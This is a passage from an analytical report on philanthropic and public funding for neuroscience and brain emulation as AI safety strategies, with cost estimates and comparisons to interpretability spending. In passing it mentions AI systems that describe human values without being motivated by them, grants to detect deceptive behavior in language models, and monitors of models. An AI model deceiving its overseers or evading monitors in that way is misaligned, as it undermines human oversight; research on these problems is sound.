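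The memo's author thinks both plans would probably fail, mainly because of timing. The author expects AGI within 20 years, and probably within five to ten, but even optimistic forecasts put human emulation in the 2040s. AGI could speed up the remaining research, but some steps would still take months. Neurons grown in a dish need one to three months to mature, and researchers would want to test the whole process on mice before scanning a human brain, because the scan destroys it. The author estimates that the first human emulation would come at least six months after AGI, and more likely over a year, and AI systems would keep improving during that time.

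Emulations would also be expensive to run. The brain has about 170 trillion connections, and a computer would have to hold the state of each one in memory. The memo's central estimate is that one emulation would need 20,000 H100s, a type of Nvidia chip widely used for AI. At $2 an hour for each chip, that would cost $40,000 an hour. The emulation might think up to five times as fast as a person, so an hour's worth of human thought would cost $8,000–40,000, which is 40 to 200 times the price of an expert who charges $200 an hour. A customer who paid $100,000 for an upload would spend that much again to run it for two and a half hours.

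Cheaper chips would lower the cost of emulation, but also of AI. Using simpler model neurons or training a smaller network to imitate the emulation could save more, but these shortcuts might lose whatever made the emulation trustworthy.

An emulated person also may not be safer than an AI system. Developers can inspect and test AI systems in ways they couldn't with a person, and nobody knows how a person would react to being emulated. Researchers could study an emulation to learn about human values, but they can already interview living people, and language models have learned a lot about values from human writing.

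This part of the memo is persuasive about cost and timing, but less so about trust. AI systems can describe human values very well without being motivated by them. A faithful emulation would have human motives, which is the main reason anyone wants one. But if it arrives after AI systems have become much more capable than people, good motives may not give it much influence.

Emulation also carries a moral risk that the memo leaves out. If emulated people can suffer, a cruel person with enough computing power could make many copies of somebody and torture them. One commenter on an earlier proposal to speed up emulation thought this risk outweighed every benefit.

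### What $100 million would buy

The memo's author sees one situation in which emulations might matter, where governments recognize that further AI development is too dangerous and agree to a moratorium, giving researchers time to build and use emulations. The author then estimates how much a $100 million donation made before AGI would help.

If AGI is five years away, the author guesses that all the emulation research done before then would shorten the later work by one month. A $100 million donation would pay for about 30% of that research, so it would save 0.3 months, or nine days. The estimate is similar if AGI is three or ten years away, because more time would allow more useful research but make the donation a smaller share of the total.

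Finishing nine days sooner only helps if the moratorium would have collapsed during those nine days. Let *T* be the number of months it takes to build an emulation, Δ the number of months saved, and *h* the moratorium's constant risk of collapse per month. The chance that the saved time makes the difference is approximately:

$$V = e^{-hT}\left(1-e^{-h\Delta}\right) \approx h\Delta\,e^{-hT}$$

The term e<sup>−hT</sup> is the chance that the moratorium lasts for *T* months, and *h*Δ is roughly the chance that it then collapses within the extra time. A very stable moratorium makes speed unimportant, because the emulations will be ready in time anyway. A very fragile one will collapse long before they are ready. The value is highest in between, when the moratorium's expected length equals the time needed to build an emulation, so that *h* = 1/*T*:

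$$V^* = \frac{\Delta}{eT} = \frac{0.3}{2.718 \times 12} \approx 0.9\%$$

The author uses 12 months for *T*, then lowers the result to 0.3% because the moratorium is unlikely to be exactly the ideal length.

The next step is to ask how likely this situation is. The author gives a 10% chance that emulations would be useful in principle, meaning that copies of trusted people would make the world safer in a way that nothing cheaper could. If so, there is a 10% chance that governments could agree to a moratorium. Together these give 1%. The author then assumes that having emulations before the moratorium collapsed would lower existential risk by 1,000 basis points. A basis point is 0.01 percentage points, so this is a reduction of 10 percentage points. The donation's expected benefit is:

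$$0.003 \times 0.01 \times 1{,}000 = 0.03 \text{ basis points}$$

That is about three chances in a million of preventing an existential catastrophe. At the same rate, $1 billion would buy 0.3 basis points.

Every number in that product is a guess, and the result changes in proportion to each one. The last column of the table shows the result if the chance that emulations would be useful is 50% instead of 10%.

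| Donation | Time saved | Total risk reduction | Reduction per $1 billion | Reduction per $1 billion if emulations are 50% likely to be useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 0.15 months | 0.015 basis points | 1.5 basis points | 7.5 basis points |
| $100 million | 0.3 months | 0.03 basis points | 0.3 basis points | 1.5 basis points |
| $1 billion | 0.5 months | 0.05 basis points | 0.05 basis points | 0.25 basis points |

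Small donations achieve much more per dollar because the field is too small to spend large sums well. The first $10 million achieves half as much as $100 million does. The author thinks a $10 million donation might be worthwhile but $1 billion clearly would not be. Even under the more generous assumption, $1 billion achieves less per dollar than $10 million does under the original one.

The memo's summary says emulations would probably arrive several years after AGI, but its calculation uses a build time of one year. Using three years lowers the best possible value of *V* from 0.9% to 0.3%.

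If a moratorium began before AGI, emulation might take 20 years without help from advanced AI, and early research would be more valuable because no AI system would soon make it obsolete. Only the ratio of Δ to *T* matters in the formula for the best case, so $100 million would achieve as much as in the memo if it saved six months out of the 20 years. That doesn't seem impossible for a field with fewer than 500 people. But the moratorium would have to last a very long time.

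The calculation also leaves out the value of any intermediate findings. If research on small brains explained how innate drives work, it could help alignment without anyone emulating a human. Donors who care mainly about this benefit should judge it separately, and they may find that a wiring map of the relevant regions is a cheaper way to get it.

The published replies hardly discuss these numbers. One commenter agreed that emulation was a bad investment for reducing AI risk, but mostly worried that readers would ignore the memo because the author had written it with Claude. The author replied that Claude had written most of the appendices, but that the ideas were the author's own. Those appendices contain many of the cost estimates, so a specialist should check the estimates before a donor relies on them.

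### The danger of partial emulations

Another essay from 2026 argues that emulation research would do harm. Its author would welcome an accurate digital human, who might become much more intelligent and stop dangerous AI. But researchers would first create many partial emulations, which AI developers could use to build more powerful systems. In the author's view, solving anywhere from 5% to 95% of the problem would therefore be bad, and most projects that made progress would end up in that range.

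The author uses "partial emulation" to mean anything that reproduces part of what makes human brains powerful, even if it can't talk or think. A very accurate model of how a single neuron changes over several days might count, because engineers could copy the neuron's learning rule.

The argument depends on progress being gradual. Some parts of the brain are easier to reach, record or simulate than others, so researchers will understand some parts years before the rest. They will be tempted to use machine learning for the missing parts, training them until the whole system works. The result might act like a particular person for 30 seconds and then become less like them as its artificial learning rules took over. Training a system to be useful is easier than making it human in the right ways, so this approach would probably add ability faster than it added human values.

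Researchers could avoid the most dangerous knowledge by leaving out learning, but the author thinks an emulated person who can't learn anything new would be about as useful as today's chatbots. An emulation needs to learn to help much, and that ability would also make its parts valuable to AI companies. The author also doubts that a secret project could solve the whole problem without leaks, because it would need many specialists and many years.

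Some commenters were unconvinced, and one argued that partial emulations would change little because AI companies are already making rapid progress without help from neuroscience. The author replied that this undermines the case for emulation too, because an emulated person could only protect the world from AI by having some important ability that AI systems still lacked. In that case, the researchers who built the emulation would have been the first to put that ability into a computer.

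That reply counts against the plan to build a digital guardian. It counts less against more limited goals, such as learning how the brain produces compassion, because they don't require an emulation to outperform AI at anything.

Steven Byrnes mostly agreed with the essay. He would guess that an emulation research project was harmful if he knew nothing else about it, although he holds that view weakly. He made an exception for connectomics, as he had in 2023. Thousands of studies have already examined the cortex, and he doubts that a whole-brain map would reveal much more about how it learns. But researchers carefully describe only about ten of the steering subsystem's few thousand groups of neurons each year, so at the current pace they would need centuries to finish. A connectome could show them which groups to study first.

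Byrnes also argued that AI developers need a powerful learning method to build AGI, so somebody will look for one whatever safety researchers do. In his view, developers could still build AGI without knowing how to give it good motives, and work on motives may never happen unless someone makes a special effort. He would accept a very small risk of speeding up AGI in return for progress on motives.

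The essayist was tempted by the argument but didn't fully accept it. Many alignment researchers have believed they were making a similar trade, but the essayist thinks they mostly ended up speeding up AI. Grantmakers often couldn't tell in advance which projects would speed it up. The essayist also suspects that research that avoids the core of intelligence can't explain what an intelligent mind will value.

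Part of the disagreement is about timing. The essay's author thinks AGI is more likely than not to be over 20 years away and hopes for a long pause, which makes even a small acceleration harmful. Byrnes thinks AGI will probably come sooner and considers such a pause extremely unlikely. Yet he now talks about a basic human connectome in about 2040, or 2050 if money is short, though in 2023 he thought the 2030s were not a crazy hope. On these dates, the human connectome he most wants could arrive before or after AGI.

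The earlier memo estimates how much emulation research would speed up AI. It puts the share of AI progress that comes from neuroscience at 3%. Brain research strongly influenced the original idea of neural networks and the design of early image-recognition networks, but it contributed little or nothing to most later advances, including the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots. A donation of $100 million would equal about 7% of one year's spending on the relevant kinds of neuroscience. Multiplying 3% by 7% gives a speedup of 0.21% of a year, or 0.8 days. The low and high estimates are 0.2 and four days.

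This doesn't really answer the essay, because the 3% figure comes mainly from history, and the essay says neuroscience has given AI so little because it hasn't yet progressed far. A project that got close to emulating a human might be much more useful to AI companies than any past neuroscience. The estimate is more convincing for $100 million, which would probably not get anyone close to an emulation.

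On the memo's figures, $100 million would lower existential risk by 0.0003 percentage points and bring AGI forward by 0.0021 years, or less than a day. The memo calls a day of acceleration negligible, but the expected benefit is also extremely small. The harm would exceed the benefit if losing a year of preparation for AGI raised the risk by more than about 0.14 percentage points. Anyone who thinks a one-year delay would make AGI even slightly safer could easily believe that. If emulations were 50% likely to be useful, the threshold would be about 0.7 percentage points.

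## How large the pool is, and its share of neuroscience spending

Donors put perhaps $20 million a year into brain research and brain-inspired AI for AI safety. The estimate is about $1 million if it includes only explicit safety funding, and about $175 million if it includes, in full, all funding for which the funder or recipient cites safety. These are annual rates for the mid-2020s, and the two larger ones consist mostly of pledges.

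All three leave out government grants, investments in companies such as Eon, and unfunded requests, such as the $150 million that Marblestone and Payne want from Congress.

### Adding up the grants

Each grant or pledge contributes its amount, divided by the number of years it covers and multiplied by the share that is for AI safety:

$$A = \sum_i s_i\,\frac{G_i}{n_i}$$

Here *G* is the amount, *n* is the number of years, and *s* is the share, from 0 to 1. For example, Astera's pledge of $600 million over ten years comes to $60 million a year. If safety is 10% of the reason for the pledge, it adds $6 million to the annual total.

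Several donors have published no figures, so some of the amounts are guesses. The Foresight Institute's neuroscience grants come to roughly $2 million from August 2023 to the end of 2026, or $0.6 million a year, and most of that is announced budget. Amaranth hasn't said what its roadmap and NeuroAI staff cost, but half a million dollars a year would pay two or three people. Astera's fellowship for Steven Byrnes might cost $0.2 million a year.

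Amaranth's larger grants are harder to estimate. The foundation reports nearly $100 million in grants altogether, some of it for research on aging. The table uses a figure of $10 million a year, based on the assumption that half of that total went to neuroscience tools over five years.

E11 Bio also has donors who aren't known to care about AI safety. If it received Convergent Research's average of $33 million over five to seven years, and its four listed supporters gave equal amounts, the three besides James Fickel gave about $4 million a year in total.

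| Funding | Annual amount | Low | Central (share counted) | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foresight's neuroscience grants (budgets and payments) | $0.6 million | $0.6 million | $0.6 million (100%) | $0.6 million |
| Amaranth's roadmap and NeuroAI staff (guess) | $0.5 million | $0.5 million | $0.5 million (100%) | $0.5 million |
| Astera's fellowship for Byrnes (guess) | $0.2 million | – | $0.1 million (50%) | $0.2 million |
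| Amaranth's grants for neuroscience tools (payments and pledges) | $10 million | – | $2.5 million (25%) | $10 million |
| Astera's neuroscience program (pledge) | $60 million | – | $6 million (10%) | $60 million |
| Astera's AGI program (pledge) | $100 million | – | $10 million (10%) | $100 million |
| E11 Bio's other donors (guess) | $4 million | – | – (0%) | $4 million |
| **Total** | | **$1.1 million** | **$19.7 million** | **$175.3 million** |

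The percentages in the central column are estimates, since no donor has published a figure. The estimate for Amaranth is 25% because Fickel seems to care about AI safety, but the tools he pays for also serve medicine and basic science. The estimate for Astera is 10% because safety looks like a minor and indirect motive for its neuroscience program. McCaleb mentions safety more openly when he talks about AGI, so a higher share for that program would be defensible.

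The high column is a ceiling. Nobody seriously thinks that Doris Tsao's research on perception is entirely an AI safety project.

### One donor decides the total

Astera accounts for $16 million of the central estimate and $160 million of the high one. Each percentage point of its money that counts as AI safety funding adds $1.6 million a year, more than all the explicit safety funding. The central estimate would be about $12 million if 5% counted and about $44 million if 25% did.

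No other assumption affects the central estimate nearly as much. If Amaranth spent twice as much on neuroscience as the table assumes, the estimate would rise by $2.5 million. If Foresight spent as much every year as its 2025 budget allowed, the estimate would rise by less than $1 million.

Astera's AGI program may not count as neuroscience, since much of the money will probably pay for engineers and computing. Without the program, the central estimate falls to about $10 million and the high estimate to about $75 million.

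The two Astera pledges might overlap. *Funding and Framing Impact in the Neuro Frontier* gives a single commitment of more than $1 billion over ten years, for "research, fellowships, and investments", and doesn't mention a separate $600 million. If the smaller pledge were part of the larger one, the central estimate would be about $14 million. The table treats them as separate, as Forbes does.

An even split over ten years probably overstates what Astera is spending now. It announced the programs in December 2025 and February 2026, and new research groups need time to hire people and buy equipment. Its payments for 2026 could be well below $160 million, with larger ones later.

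One new donor of Astera's size could make the estimate obsolete. The same newsletter describes a forecast by the writer Nan Ransohoff that soaring company valuations and stock market listings will bring $37–100 billion a year into philanthropy. If neuroscience for AI safety received a thousandth of the lower figure, it would get $37 million a year, nearly twice the central estimate. Ransohoff thinks good organizations to fund will be scarcer than money.

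### Counting the same dollars twice

Adding up the amounts that organizations report could easily give a total that is much too high, because several of them may report the same money. Suppose a donor gives $1 million to a regranting organization, which keeps 20% for administration and passes $800,000 to a laboratory. The donor reports $1 million, the regranter reports $800,000 in grants, and the laboratory reports $800,000 in income. These add up to $2.6 million, although only $800,000 paid for research.

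This could happen with E11 Bio. Fickel supports it through Amaranth, and Convergent Research also lists him as a supporter. Adding Amaranth's grants, Convergent's $400 million and E11's own budget could count some of his money three times. The table includes it once, under Amaranth, and the row for E11's other donors excludes the quarter assumed to be his.

The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* is a smaller example. Foresight has presented the report as work it funded, but the title page lists only the Fieldcrest Foundation as funder. Each may have paid for part of it, or one may have passed on the other's money. Maximilian Schons, who led the project, writes in Asimov Press that he and his colleagues spent more than 3,500 hours on it. At $100 an hour, that would be $350,000. Counting that sum twice would barely affect the central estimate but would raise the low one by almost a third.

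Fieldcrest's motive is unclear. The report lists easier alignment as one hoped-for benefit of brain emulation, along with basic science and faster testing of treatments. Schons says he began mainly because of the risks from advanced AI but is now less sure that emulation would reduce them, because AI is developing so fast. On that evidence, Fieldcrest's money is recipient-argued, so it doesn't belong in the low estimate.

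When money passes through several organizations, it makes most sense to count it under the last one that chose the project, because that organization's reasons determined what the money funded. Foresight's reviewers, for instance, decide which brain research its backers' money pays for.

### Compared with spending on brain emulation

The 2026 memo on emulation and AI risk includes a guess that brain emulation alone receives "low tens of millions" of dollars a year. This report's central estimate is about the same size, but that is mostly a coincidence, because more than 80% of it is Astera's money and brain emulation is not the goal of either Astera program.

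Only Foresight's grants and part of Amaranth's support for E11 clearly help emulation, and together they probably account for no more than $1–2 million of the central estimate. If the memo is right, most of the money for emulation must come from investors, governments, universities, and donors with other motives, though the memo doesn't include a breakdown.

The number of researchers provides a rough check. The State of Brain Emulation Report estimates that fewer than 500 people work on emulation, and some are presumably students or work on it only part of the time. At $100,000 each, 500 people would cost $50 million a year, so a total in the low tens of millions is plausible.

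The memo also assumes that spending will grow. Its assumed total is $100 million (about $33 million a year) if AGI is three years away, $250 million ($50 million a year) if it is five years away, and $600 million ($60 million a year) if it is ten years away.

*State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (State of Brain Emulation Report, 2025) groups possible projects by price. The low estimate would pay for about one project a year from the $1 million group, such as a detailed technical roadmap. The central estimate would pay for one or two from the $10 million group, such as imaging and reconstructing ten cubic millimeters of mouse brain. A first mouse connectome is in the $100 million group, so it would take all the funding in the central estimate for five years.

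### What counts as neuroscience spending

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) has the largest well-documented neuroscience budget. *Establishing a baseline* (Mesa, 2025) puts the total for NIH grants in the agency's neuroscience category at $10.5 billion in 2024, up from $4.2 billion in 2008. Neuroscience grew from 17% to 28% of the money the agency awards to outside researchers.

This category is very broad. According to NIH's *Funding for Various Research, Condition, and Disease Categories (RCDC)* (2026), software sorts projects by searching for terms that NIH experts have chosen, and the definitions include clinical, behavioral and social research as well as basic science. A project can also belong to several categories. A study of memory loss after a stroke might count toward neuroscience, stroke and aging, so adding the categories together would count some projects more than once.

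NIH published its 2025 figures in June 2026, but they aren't fully comparable with earlier ones because the agency changed its method to reduce double counting. Some totals fell for that reason alone (NIH, 2026). The agency's whole budget was $47.0 billion in fiscal year 2025, only 0.6% less than the year before (Congressional Research Service, 2026), so its spending on neuroscience was probably still around $10 billion.

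The BRAIN Initiative is a smaller and more relevant comparison, because it pays for tools that record and map brains. Congress raised its budget from $321 million in 2025 to $429 million for 2026, according to the Society for Neuroscience's update *Congress Passes FY26 LHHS Appropriations Bill* (2026). Ten NIH institutes run the program, so its budget overlaps with the $10.5 billion.

No one seems to have published a total for large private foundations' spending on neuroscience. López Lloreda (2025), in *Which sources fund your neuroscience research?*, asked 33 heads of neuroscience laboratories where their money came from. On average, 59% came from governments and 22% from companies, associations, institutes and nonprofits. If the same proportions held for American neuroscience, and the NIH supplied all the government money, nongovernmental funding would be about $4 billion a year.

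That figure is very rough because the sample had only 33 laboratories, ten of them outside the United States, and a small laboratory counted as much as a large one. The $4 billion also includes money from companies, so foundations must give less than that.

The pool would be best compared with spending on basic research into how brains compute, since that is what donors hope to apply to AI. The memo on emulation defines this research as systems neuroscience, computational neuroscience, connectomics and the biophysics of cells. It excludes the clinical and disease research that makes up most of what it calls a $30 billion neuroscience enterprise. It estimates spending on the basic research at $1–2 billion a year in one place and $2–4 billion in another, so $1–4 billion is a fair range.

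| Comparison | Annual spending | Low estimate | Central estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All neuroscience, worldwide | about $30 billion | 0.004% | 0.07% | 0.6% |
| NIH neuroscience grants, 2024 | $10.5 billion | 0.01% | 0.2% | 1.7% |
| Nongovernmental funding, US (very rough) | about $4 billion | 0.03% | 0.5% | 4% |
| Computation-related basic research, worldwide | $1–4 billion | 0.03–0.1% | 0.5–2% | 4–18% |
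| BRAIN Initiative, 2025 and 2026 | $321–429 million | 0.3% | 5–6% | 41–55% |

The rows for the NIH and the BRAIN Initiative compare private money with public budgets that don't contain it, so they show relative size rather than a share. The row for computation-related research is the closest to a true share, with a central range of 0.5–2%. That range is somewhat high, because half the central estimate comes from Astera's AGI program.

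### Cuts and delays in US funding

Budgets for American neuroscience look fairly stable, but researchers are winning fewer grants. In 2025, the NIH awarded 37% fewer new neuroscience-related grants than its average for the previous nine years, although it spent nearly its whole budget (Mesa, 2025, *NIH awarded 37 percent fewer neuroscience-related grants in 2025*).

The main cause was a new policy of paying more multiyear grants in full at the start. Suppose a project costs $500,000 a year for five years. The NIH used to count $500,000 against each year's budget. If it pays everything in the first year, the project uses $2.5 million of that year's budget, and four similar projects may have to wait. The National Institute of Mental Health made 427 new grants in 2025, compared with 820 in 2024, on almost the same budget.

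This also makes the NIH's totals harder to compare with the estimates above, which divide each grant by the number of years it covers. Some of what the NIH spent in 2025 will pay for research in 2028 or 2029.

The White House had proposed a much deeper cut for 2026, reducing the entire NIH budget to $27.9 billion. Congress instead approved $47.2 billion, slightly more than in 2025. The Transmitter (2026) reported that the final law raised the BRAIN Initiative's budget by a third but kept the multiyear approach.

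The NIH BRAIN Initiative's budget has risen and fallen mainly because of temporary funding from the 21st Century Cures Act, a 2016 law that set aside a different amount for it each year. The act provided $450 million in 2023, $172 million in 2024 and $91 million in 2025, according to the initiative's *Understanding the BRAIN Initiative Budget*. In 2023 Congress also cut the program's regular funding by $238 million, to $230 million, and didn't restore it when the Cures Act money shrank.

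The Cures Act supplied $195 million to the BRAIN Initiative for 2026, the last year of that funding. If Congress doesn't replace the money, the initiative will have about $234 million in 2027, a drop of 45%. The Transmitter's *Letter asks Congress for nearly $500 million to sustain BRAIN Initiative* reports that 150 organizations have asked for $468 million.

Congress has not yet settled funding levels for science agencies, according to Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*, and the temporary law that keeps the agencies running expires on December 11, 2026. Cognitive science faces a separate problem at the National Science Foundation, whose directorate for social and behavioral research had announced no new calls for proposals by late August and had not replaced program officers who had left, according to The Transmitter's *Future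 unclear for U.S. federal funding of cognitive science* (2026).

The BRAIN Initiative may lose $195 million. That is about ten times the central estimate of what safety donors spend, and more than even the high estimate, so those donors couldn't fill the gap. If better tools for studying brains will help AI safety, the vote in Congress probably matters more than any grant described so far.

### The figure of $0.5 billion

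*State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* gives a much lower figure, putting total global funding for "basic neuroscience" at roughly $0.5 billion a year over the past 20 years, or about 1% of the NIH's annual budget. The State of Brain Emulation Report's *Press & Media* repeats the figure but omits the 20-year period, so it reads like a current budget.

The percentage is right, since 1% of $47 billion is $0.47 billion. But the $0.5 billion can't be a total for basic neuroscience in the usual sense. NIH neuroscience grants alone rose from $4.2 billion to $10.5 billion between 2008 and 2024. If they averaged about $7 billion, a $0.5 billion total would mean that at most 7% of that money went to basic research, even if no other agency, country or foundation spent anything.

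The BRAIN Initiative's budget was $620 million in 2022 and $680 million in 2023, so in both years this one American program exceeded the supposed worldwide average of $0.5 billion. Its budgets for 2022 to 2025 add up to about $2 billion. State of Brain Emulation Report notes elsewhere on its website that the European Union's Human Brain Project began in 2013 with roughly €1 billion for a decade. At $0.5 billion a year, worldwide spending over 20 years would total $10 billion. Those four budgets and the Human Brain Project would account for $3.1 billion of that, leaving $6.9 billion for the BRAIN Initiative's first eight years and every other basic neuroscience project in the world.

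The at-a-glance summary doesn't give a source or a breakdown for the figure, which may refer to the recording, mapping and modeling work that brain emulation needs. The full report estimates that fewer than 5,000 people work on emulation or in overlapping areas of neuroscience, hardware and software. At $100,000 each, they would cost up to $0.5 billion a year. The match could be a coincidence, but emulation work fits the report's subject much better than "basic neuroscience" does.

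The figure also supports the report's appeal for money. The next sentence in the summary says that any funder entering the field "can have outsized impact", which sounds more convincing when the total is small. The people involved have some interest in the field's growth. According to *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, one author owns shares in Eon Systems, and Schons's company coordinated the project and administered its funds. Nothing indicates that anyone chose the number to help raise money, and the claim that emulation is a tiny field would be true without it.

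The memo on emulation and AI risk repeats the $0.5 billion figure in its main text, but its appendices use the $1–2 billion and $2–4 billion figures for computation-related research. These figures can't all be right, because computation-related research is only part of basic neuroscience and can't cost more than all of it.

The memo's conclusions depend on the figure used for annual spending on relevant neuroscience. It estimates that $100 million for emulation would equal 7% of that spending and bring AGI forward by 0.8 days. If the world spent only $0.5 billion a year, the same $100 million would equal 20% and bring AGI forward by about 2.2 days. If the world spent $4 billion, the speedup would be about a quarter of a day.

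The $0.5 billion figure would also mislead donors. It makes the central estimate look like 4% of the world's spending on basic neuroscience, when the estimate is probably 2% or less of spending on computation-related research alone. Until someone publishes a breakdown, it would be better not to use the figure as a budget for neuroscience.

### Private investment that doesn't cite AI safety

Investors put far more money into neurotechnology than donors put into neuroscience for AI safety. *2025 Neurotech Funding Snapshot* (Rao, 2026) reports $4.8 billion in private investments across 140 deals in 2025, or about $34 million per deal. The average deal was therefore larger than the central estimate of the safety pool for a whole year. The safety pool is equivalent to between 0.02% and 4% of the $4.8 billion, with a central estimate of 0.4%.

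Rao calls the analysis subjective and approximate and wants it to attract new investors to the industry, which is a reason to be a little cautious about the total. Companies also take several years to spend what they raise. If the $4.8 billion lasted three years, the central ratio would be about 1.2%.

The difference in motive matters more than the exact ratio. Investors expect companies to sell something, such as an implant that lets a paralyzed person control a computer, but a map of the circuits behind compassion has no obvious customer.

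Some of the money is nevertheless connected to philanthropy. Merge Labs launched in 2026 with $252 million, more than the high estimate of what all the donors give in a year. Its team and early technical direction came partly from Forest Neurotech, the ultrasound nonprofit that Amaranth supports. Fickel's grant may have helped to attract the investment, but none of it counts as AI safety funding, because the investors want a successful company.

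Flourish, another private effort that doesn't cite AI safety, had a reported $500 million in 2026. If it spent all of that in one year, the central estimate of the safety pool would be 4% of its spending, with a range from 0.2% to 35%. If it spent the money evenly over ten years, the central estimate would be 39% of its annual budget, and the high estimate would be three and a half times that budget.

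Private funding can also disappear quickly. *Funding and Framing Impact in the Neuro Frontier* mentions Nexus, a fund that invested more than $100 million in autism, bipolar disorder and Parkinson's disease within two years and then closed. During those two years Nexus, which had no stated interest in AI safety, spent at more than twice the rate of the central estimate.

### Why a small pool doesn't prove neglect

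AI safety can use neuroscience that was funded for other purposes, because researchers publish most of what they learn. These ratios therefore don't mean that hardly anyone is producing the neuroscience that AI safety needs. Byrnes, whose salary came from safety donors, developed his theory of the steering subsystem largely by reading other people's neuroscience. Health agencies had paid for many of the experiments he read about.

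Public agencies were also the main funders of the mouse study that best supports the Enigma Project's method, and they are now funding connectomics. The federal BRAIN CONNECTS program aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and to have the infrastructure for a complete wiring map by 2033, according to Schons's essay in Asimov Press. Alignment researchers could use such a map as easily as other scientists.

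Companies also contribute. Schons reports that Google Research's PATHFINDER, a tool that traces neurons automatically, reduces human proofreading about 80-fold. That would lower the cost of proofreading a mouse connectome from Wellcome's estimate of $7–21 billion to about $90–260 million. The calculation is rough because a result from one set of images may not hold for a whole brain. But if it is even close, Google, which has commercial reasons to improve its software, may have done more to make brain maps affordable than all the explicit safety funding so far.

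General neuroscience funding won't necessarily cover the research that AI safety needs. Health agencies mostly fund research related to disease, so the NIH could double its neuroscience budget without adding much to what we know about compassion.

Whether research is neglected therefore depends more on its subject than on the funder's motive. Byrnes's point that researchers are describing the steering subsystem very slowly is better evidence of neglect than any ratio in the table. Someone could test his claim by searching the NIH's public database for grants on social behavior in the hypothalamus and brainstem, then adding up the amounts. Another $5 million from a safety donor would make little difference if the total were $200 million a year, but would double the field's funding if it were $5 million.

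## Compared with spending on interpretability

Interpretability is the most natural field to compare with neuroscience as a use of AI safety money. Both try to explain a neural network from the inside, but interpretability researchers study the AI systems that might cause harm. They can also record every unit, alter any of them, and run exactly the same input again.

A result from late 2026 shows how much this access helps. Goodfire, an interpretability start-up, tested whether individual neurons in a language model make sense on their own. Its researchers removed the weakest 92% of the neurons' activations, and the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose by only 2.9%. They also found that most neurons fire in one kind of context and for one reason. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) praises the work but points out that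 the leading AI companies keep their models' designs secret, so nobody outside those companies knows whether the result applies to their models.

No neuroscientist could do the equivalent experiment. They would have to record every neuron in an animal's brain, silence exactly the weakest nine-tenths of the responses to each sight or sound, and then repeat that sight or sound with nothing else changed.

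### Grants

No funder seems to have published a total for interpretability alone, so it has to be estimated from larger budgets. The largest is that of Coefficient Giving, whose technical safety team made more than $150 million in grants in 2025, according to MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, an advertisement for a fellowship on that team. Open Philanthropy (2025), which has since renamed itself Coefficient, listed 21 research areas in its call for technical proposals, and about seven of them concern interpretability. If $150 million were divided evenly among the 21 areas, interpretability would receive about $50 million.

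That is probably too high, because the team also supports large organizations that do many other things. Granted AI reports that Coefficient expected to spend about $40 million on the call itself, and a third of that is $13 million. A central guess is $30 million, or a fifth of the team's grants. That would pay for about 40 grants the size of the one for Christopher Potts's interpretability research at Stanford, which Longterm Wiki's *Grant* lists as $743,500.

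Schmidt Sciences, the nonprofit founded by Eric and Wendy Schmidt, has a pilot program specifically for interpretability, which funds methods that detect deceptive behavior in language models and steer their reasoning away from it. UC Santa Cruz's *Open call* (2026) lists grants of $300,000 to $1 million per project for one to three years. Schmidt doesn't seem to have announced how many grants it will make, but ten two-year grants of $650,000 would cost about $3.3 million a year. It had earlier awarded more than $10 million to 27 AI safety projects, some of which may involve interpretability (Schmidt Sciences, 2025). Another 2026 call, on trustworthy AI, offers up to $5 million per project.

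The Alignment Project, the British-led fund, now has £27 million, according to *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. My Research Connect's *AISI Alignment Project* lists at least 11 priority areas, including interpretability and cognitive science as separate areas. An equal split across 11 areas would give each about £2.5 million (roughly $3.3 million) over one to three years.

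The AI Safety Fund, which leading AI companies and several philanthropists set up in 2023, adds no measurable amount to spending on interpretability. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 projects that received more than $5 million in total, and none has "interpretability" in its title. One is for "black box" monitors, which don't look inside the model.

US agencies are harder to assess. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* reported that the White House called for alignment funding in July 2025, but no resulting award for interpretability is known. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists the National Science Foundation among the funders of one branch of the field, which looks for information a model has learned but leaves out of its answers. The table includes this money with grants from the Survival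 and Flourishing Fund, Manifund, Astera and others, and the amount is a guess.

| Funder | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $13 million | $30 million | $50 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $1 million | $4 million | $10 million |
| Alignment Project | $1 million | $2 million | $3 million |
| AI Safety Fund | – | – | – |
| Other donors and US agencies (guess) | $1 million | $5 million | $15 million |
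| **Annual total** | **$16 million** | **$41 million** | **$78 million** |

These are annual rates based mainly on 2025 grants and 2026 calls, and they mix awards with budgets. The 2026 total could be much higher, because Coefficient was expected to give about $1 billion to AI safety that year, up from $400 million. If its interpretability grants grew in proportion, they would reach $75 million on the central guess.

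The table leaves out the nonprofit FAR.AI, which announced more than $30 million in commitments in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). Coefficient and Schmidt are among its main supporters, so including those commitments would count some dollars twice. FAR.AI also spends on governance research, fellowships and events.

### Research inside AI companies

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all have interpretability teams, but they don't seem to publish what the teams cost. The simplest estimate multiplies the number of researchers by the cost of each:

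$$C = N\,(w + k)$$

Here *N* is the number of researchers, *w* is pay and overhead per researcher, and *k* is computing per researcher.

Arb Research estimates the number of full-time staff in each branch of technical AI safety. Its estimates for the 13 interpretability branches add up to 380–930 people across companies, universities and nonprofits. Arb's reviewers say they spent only about two hours on each entry, and they have clearly counted some people more than once, since the "pragmatic" and "other" interpretability branches list the same ten names. Halving the total to allow for the double counting leaves about 190–465 people.

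If between a quarter and half of them work at AI companies, *N* is about 50–230. Fifty looks too low, since it would mean an average of only 17 people at each of the three companies. Pay (including company shares) and overhead might total $500,000 to $1.5 million per person a year, which gives an annual range of $25–345 million. For example, 100 people at $1 million each would cost $100 million.

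Only the starting headcount comes from a published source. The share at companies and the cost per person are guesses. The estimate leaves out computing because there is no good basis for choosing *k*. If computing cost as much as the researchers, the central figure would double to $200 million. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) puts annual growth in technical safety staff at 21% and ranks interpretability among the three largest categories, so a headcount from 2025 is probably too low for 2026.

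### Goodfire

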